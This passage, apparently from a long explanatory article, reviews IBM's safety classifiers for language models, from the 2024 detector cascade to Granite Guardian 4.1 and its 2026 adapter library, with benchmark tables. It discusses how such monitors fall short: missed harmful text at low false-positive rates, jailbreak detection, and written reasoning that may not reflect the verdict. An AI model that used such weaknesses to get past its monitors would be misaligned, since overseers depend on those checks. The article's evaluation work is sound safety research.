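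IBM's table also omits a relevant competitor. Gligorić and colleagues had tested a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. It wrongly flagged 17.8% of the replies and missed 26.7% of the hate speech, for an average error of 22.2%. IBM's best small system averaged 25.6%. The comparison is rough, because the difference is within the margin of error and the two papers report very different results for another classifier they both tested. Still, it gives no sign that IBM's special training had made its detectors more accurate than existing small models.

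Scoring the texts in pairs makes the remaining weakness easier to see. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) introduced a test for misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A pair counts as correct only if the system flags the abusive sentence and passes the harmless one. The paper's best simple classifier failed on about one pair in five when both sentences contained the same slur. IBM's test texts also came in pairs, and the published error rates imply that the cascade got both texts right in 59% to 67% of pairs, compared with 85% to 91% for Llama Guard.

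Small models have improved since. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a 300-million-parameter classifier from the company Fastino Labs. Its average F1 was within two points of the best of six much larger safety models, both for prompts and for responses. But it did much worse than most of them on responses from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The company lists oversensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem still to solve.

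Nagireddy and colleagues proposed combining their cascade with conformal prediction. The small detectors would handle the texts they could classify confidently and pass the rest to Llama Guard. This would spare the human reviewer and avoid much of the computation needed to run a large model on every text. The more often the small detectors abstain, the less computation this saves. Accuracy also depends on whether they abstain on the texts they would misclassify. If a detector confidently labels a text that rejects a stereotype as hate speech, it won't pass the text to Llama Guard for correction.

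## Replacing many detectors with one model: Granite Guardian

The cascade paper of July 2024 proposed using a large model only when the small detectors were unsure. On October 21, 2024, IBM released Granite Guardian, in which a larger language model does all the checking (IBM Research, *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, 2024). The first two versions had 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for each detector in the cascade.

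### How one model checks for many risks

Each 2024 detector learned one harm during training and could look for nothing else. Granite Guardian reads a written definition of the harm along with the text, so the same model can check for profanity in one call and for unsupported claims in the next. Padhi and colleagues give it an input with four parts:

1. An instruction to act as a safety agent and judge either the user's message or the assistant's.
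2. The text. To judge whether an answer is harmful, the model also sees the prompt. To judge whether an answer is faithful to a document, it sees the document.
3. The definition of the risk.
4. A question asking whether the message is harmful under that definition, to which the model must answer "Yes" or "No".

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?", which should get a "Yes" under the general definition of harm.

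The team built the models by fine-tuning Granite 3.0 on labelled examples in this format. Fine-tuning worked better on the versions that IBM had already trained to follow instructions than on the raw models. The team guesses that earlier safety training had taught those versions to distinguish desirable from undesirable outcomes.

An operator usually wants a score as well as a one-word answer. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Granite Guardian calculates its risk score from the 20 most probable tokens. Let Y be the total probability of those that contain "yes", ignoring capitals and spaces, and N the total for those that contain "no". The score is Y / (Y + N).

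Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.44, "Yes" 0.40, "yes" 0.10, "no" 0.02, and unrelated words the remaining 0.04. Then Y is 0.50 and N is 0.46, so the score is 0.50 / 0.96, or 0.52. Counting only the two capitalized words would give 0.40 / 0.84, or 0.48.

In this example the model writes "No", its single most probable token, even though the score is above 0.5. Such disagreements should be rare, because training teaches the model one spelling of each answer, but an operator who sets a threshold should apply it to the score rather than the written answer.

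### What carried over from the 2024 detectors

Eleven of the 23 people who wrote the Granite Guardian paper had also worked on the detector paper, including Padhi, Nagireddy and Sattigeri. The group presented the two projects as one line of work. The abstract of a 2024 NeurIPS talk, *Harm Detectors and Guardian Models for LLMs*, is nearly the same as the detector paper's, with "guardian models" added.

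The definitions also share sources. For social bias, Padhi and colleagues cite the list of 93 stigmas used for the stigma detector and the Latent Hatred benchmark used for the implicit-hate detector. They also cite the detector paper for its advice on labelling. But five of the ten detectors have no named successor in Granite Guardian.

| 2024 detector | Closest built-in risk in Granite Guardian 3.0 |
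|---|---|
| Explicit hate | Profanity and social bias |
| Implicit hate | Social bias |
| Stigma | Social bias |
| Gender ambiguity | None |
| Social norms | None, though "unethical behavior" overlaps with it |
| Blocklisted topics | None |
| Unfaithfulness | Groundedness |
| AI-generated text | None |
| Covert safety | None, though the general harm category may cover it |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Jailbreaking |

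Users can fill some of these gaps by writing their own definitions. For instance, a bank could describe the topics its chatbot must avoid. A written definition is unlikely to work for detecting AI-generated text, because whether a machine wrote a sentence usually doesn't depend on what the sentence means.

Neither paper reports that IBM reused any detector's weights. The team couldn't simply have continued training the old detectors, since BERT-like models and Granite have different architectures. IBM did carry over people, definitions and some training data. It also kept the small HAP model as a separate product for uses that require a fast filter that needs little compute.

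The team also kept the idea of training on contrasting examples. They had Mixtral write harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, in the style of "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" For each harmless request, they collected both compliant answers and refusals.

### Old and new on the same groundedness tests

Groundedness is the only risk for which the published figures allow a direct comparison. The 2024 unfaithfulness detector was a DeBERTa-v3-large model, a stronger relative of BERT with about 0.4 billion parameters. Achintalwar and colleagues trained it on MNLI and SNLI, two public datasets of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and on about 22,500 synthetic examples built from the question-answering sets HotPotQA and NewsQA. Granite Guardian's training also used MNLI, SNLI and HotPotQA, but replaced NewsQA with SQuAD, another question-answering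 set.

The new model also checks for two related faults in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and answers from them. One of the team's examples uses a text about Peggy Seeger, an American folksinger who has lived in Britain for over 30 years. The question is what nationality her husband's wife is, meaning Seeger herself.

- "British" fails on groundedness, because the text calls her American.
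- "She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years" is true but fails on answer relevance, because it doesn't give her nationality.
- If the user had asked for her father's name, the document would fail on context relevance, because it doesn't mention him.

Both papers report groundedness results on the same nine datasets. An older model with 11 billion parameters has the same scores in both, which suggests the two teams ran the tests the same way. The table gives AUC and includes two specialist models, WeCheck (0.4 billion parameters) and MiniCheck (7 billion).

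| Dataset | 2024 detector | WeCheck | Granite Guardian 2B | Granite Guardian 8B | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK (summaries) | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.822 | 0.851 |
| MNBM (summaries) | 0.751 | 0.830 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.817 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM (summaries) | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.753 | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| QAGS-XSum (summaries) | 0.799 | 0.814 | 0.768 | 0.836 | 0.907 |
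| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 0.779 | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.870 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 0.866 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| **Average** | **0.822** | **0.850** | **0.800** | **0.854** | **0.873** |

The 8B model beat the old detector on seven of the nine datasets, but nearly half of its total gain came from one dataset, Q². The 2B model did worse on average than the old detector, which was about a fifth of its size. WeCheck, built on the same DeBERTa family as the old detector, came within half a point of the 8B model with a twentieth of the parameters. These results give little reason to run an 8-billion-parameter model for a groundedness check alone. MiniCheck, which splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one against the source, may justify its size better.

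These datasets contain summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, so they are only a rough guide to how well the model checks answers from a company's document search. The paper gives no test results for context relevance or answer relevance.

### How well it detects harmful text

Padhi and colleagues tested the general harm definition on roughly 11,000 prompts and responses from public datasets, about 40% of them harmful. They compared Granite Guardian with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, a similar family of models. The last two columns give the share of harmful text that each model catches when the operator sets its threshold to allow a given false positive rate.

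| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision | Caught at 10% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 | 67.6% | 29.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 50.4% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.852 | 66.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.607 | 0.857 | 64.8% | 32.0% |
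| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.295 | 0.849 | 39.9% | 19.1% |

The 8B model has the best AUC and F1, but its advantage is small or absent at the false positive rates a live guardrail would need. At a 10% false positive rate, its recall is less than two percentage points higher than Llama Guard 2's, and at 1% it is lower than Llama Guard 3's. If 100 of 10,000 texts were harmful, the 8B model would catch 29 of them and wrongly flag 99 harmless texts at the 1% rate, or catch 68 and wrongly flag 990 at the 10% rate.

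ShieldGemma did poorly partly because the team ran it with only its "Dangerous Content" policy, while the datasets also counted other content, such as hate speech and sexual content, as harmful.

The choice of test datasets may also have helped Granite Guardian. It had the best scores on AegisSafetyTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which together supply about half of the test texts. All three draw, directly or indirectly, on the Anthropic collection that supplied most of the prompts in Granite Guardian's human-labelled training data. Its results on the other datasets were mixed. It had the best F1 on ToxicChat, which contains real user queries, but Llama Guard 3 did better on OpenAI's moderation set (0.792 against 0.745) and Llama Guard 2 did better on responses from XSTest (0.908 against 0.849). The other models may have had similar advantages, since the team didn't account for overlap between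 the test sets and those models' training data.

Granite Guardian caught every jailbreak prompt in ToxicChat when the definition was set to jailbreaking. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary prompts the model flagged under the same definition, so the result could come from a good detector or from one that flags too many prompts.

### What the change cost and what it bought

In March 2024, Achintalwar and colleagues argued for detectors that could run without a GPU. The 8B Granite Guardian model is about 70 times the size of a standard BERT detector and 200 times the size of the small HAP model. IBM's documentation accordingly recommends the main Granite Guardian models for assessing and monitoring other models and for spot-checking their inputs and outputs. For guardrails with tight limits on cost or delay, it recommends smaller models such as the HAP filter.

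The transparency argument, which rested on knowing a detector's training data, is weaker too. Padhi's team knew their labelled examples, but they used them to train a general language model that had already learned from an enormous amount of other text. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, the company discloses the sources of Granite's training data, which is more than many developers do, but a list of sources doesn't reveal what biases the model picked up. The 2024 objection that a language-model judge has its own biases now applies to IBM's judge as well.

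Users can change what Granite Guardian looks for by rewriting the sentence that defines a risk. IBM gives the example of a custom rule against personal information in prompts, which the model applies to a message containing a Social Security number. With the old approach, a developer would have had to train another classifier. One model is also easier to maintain than ten. But each call checks one definition, so an operator who wants separate verdicts on ten risks must make ten calls.

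Like the old detectors, Granite Guardian runs separately from the model it checks, so fine-tuning that model doesn't alter the guard.

### GuardBench and the later versions

IBM has updated the family several times.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (October 2024) | Ten built-in risks, in 2B and 8B sizes |
| 3.1 | Checks the requests that an AI agent sends to other software |
| 3.2 5B | A smaller model that can judge remarks in longer conversations and state how certain it is |
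| 3.3 8B | Can write out its reasoning before it answers |
| 4.1 8B (April 2026) | A newer base model and better handling of users' own criteria |

IBM announced that version 3.1 could detect "function calling hallucination", in which an agent sends a faulty request to a tool. In one of IBM's examples, the agent uses the name "video_id" for a value when the tool requires a different name. The 2024 paper listed harm over many turns as future work. Judging conversations partly addresses this, although the model judges only the last turn.

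The best-known outside test is GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM Research's 2025 article *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while the Nvidia and Meta models in the top ten scored 76% to 82%. Padhi said the result didn't surprise the team but that "it was good to see how well they generalized" to unfamiliar tests. The benchmark includes French, German, Italian and Spanish, although IBM had trained the models only on English. Sattigeri credited the underlying Granite model's multilingual ability, which a small English classifier wouldn't have.

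This is better evidence than IBM's own tests because another organization chose the datasets. But it covers only the versions available in early 2025. On its web page introducing version 4.1, IBM still cites the six places.

IBM Research also reported that removing redundant layers to make the 5B model sped it up by 1.4 times "without any loss in accuracy", but IBM's later figures contradict this. In IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the 5B model scores lower than version 3.1 8B on both harmful text (F1 of 0.78 against 0.79) and groundedness (balanced accuracy of 0.665 against 0.709).

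The same model card compares the two latest versions. Every figure except the first is balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Groundedness | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Faulty tool requests | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Users' criteria: IFEval | 0.458 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| Users' criteria: InfoBench, human labels | 0.535 | 0.706 | 0.688 |

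Version 4.1 is much better than 3.3 at applying users' criteria and slightly worse at detecting harm. IBM had offered custom definitions since the first release, with a warning to test them, yet version 3.3 did about as well as guessing on these two tests. The tests mostly check whether a response follows instructions such as "wrap the response in quotation marks" or whether a list of places contains places. They show that 4.1 can follow an unfamiliar rule, but applying a company's policy on medical advice or harassment takes more judgment than checking punctuation.

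Written reasoning barely changes accuracy, lowering the score slightly in four of the five tests. It is useful because it shows people a reason for the verdict. In an example from IBM, an answer claims that a 1964 film premiered in 1922. According to the model's reasoning, the 1922 date is the birthday of the man who first showed the film. But IBM Research warns that the reasoning "may not be faithful", meaning it may differ from what produced the verdict. An auditor can use it as a lead to check, but not as a record of how the model decided.

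IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for 3.3 with additional risk definitions. Customers who mainly need harm detection have less reason to switch. The 4.1 model card lists only ten built-in criteria, compared with thirteen in IBM's documentation based on 3.3.

### Dividing the work again

In 2026 IBM also began to split the guard's work into specialized parts. IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* contains four LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that fit a language model to one task while leaving its original weights unchanged:

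- Guardian Core does the job of Granite Guardian, judging text against safety risks and other criteria.
- Factuality Detection looks for claims that conflict with the supplied sources, including cases where the sources contradict one another.
- Factuality Correction rewrites an answer to remove such errors.
- Policy Guardrails decides whether a situation complies with a written policy, and can answer "Ambiguous" when it can't tell.

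This is only a partial return to the 2024 design. One adapter still covers hate, violence, jailbreaking and the rest, so IBM has divided the work by type of task rather than type of harm. The "Ambiguous" answer revives an idea from IBM's implicit-hate detector, which could abstain when both labels seemed plausible.

IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* gives the reasons for the change. Teams can train, test and replace one adapter without touching the others, and a small model with the right adapter can match a larger one on a narrow task. In the post's main example, which comes from a companion library, a 3-billion-parameter Granite model scored 51% on IFEval when IBM only prompted it to check whether an answer met a set of requirements, and 84% with an adapter trained for that job. The higher score is about the same as that of the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 4.1, though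 the two tests may not be identical.

A model that switches adapters normally has to process the whole conversation again. IBM uses a type of adapter called activated LoRA that lets the model reuse its earlier computation, so a safety check can follow an answer with little delay.

IBM Research promotes the library as a way for a model to check safety "without a separate guardrail model". This design gives up some of the independence that the 2024 group wanted. Each adapter depends on the weights of the Granite model it was made for, so a company that fine-tunes that model may change how its safety check behaves and would need to test the check again. A company whose chatbot runs on another developer's model can't build in the check this way. It would have to run a Granite model alongside the chatbot as a separate guardrail.
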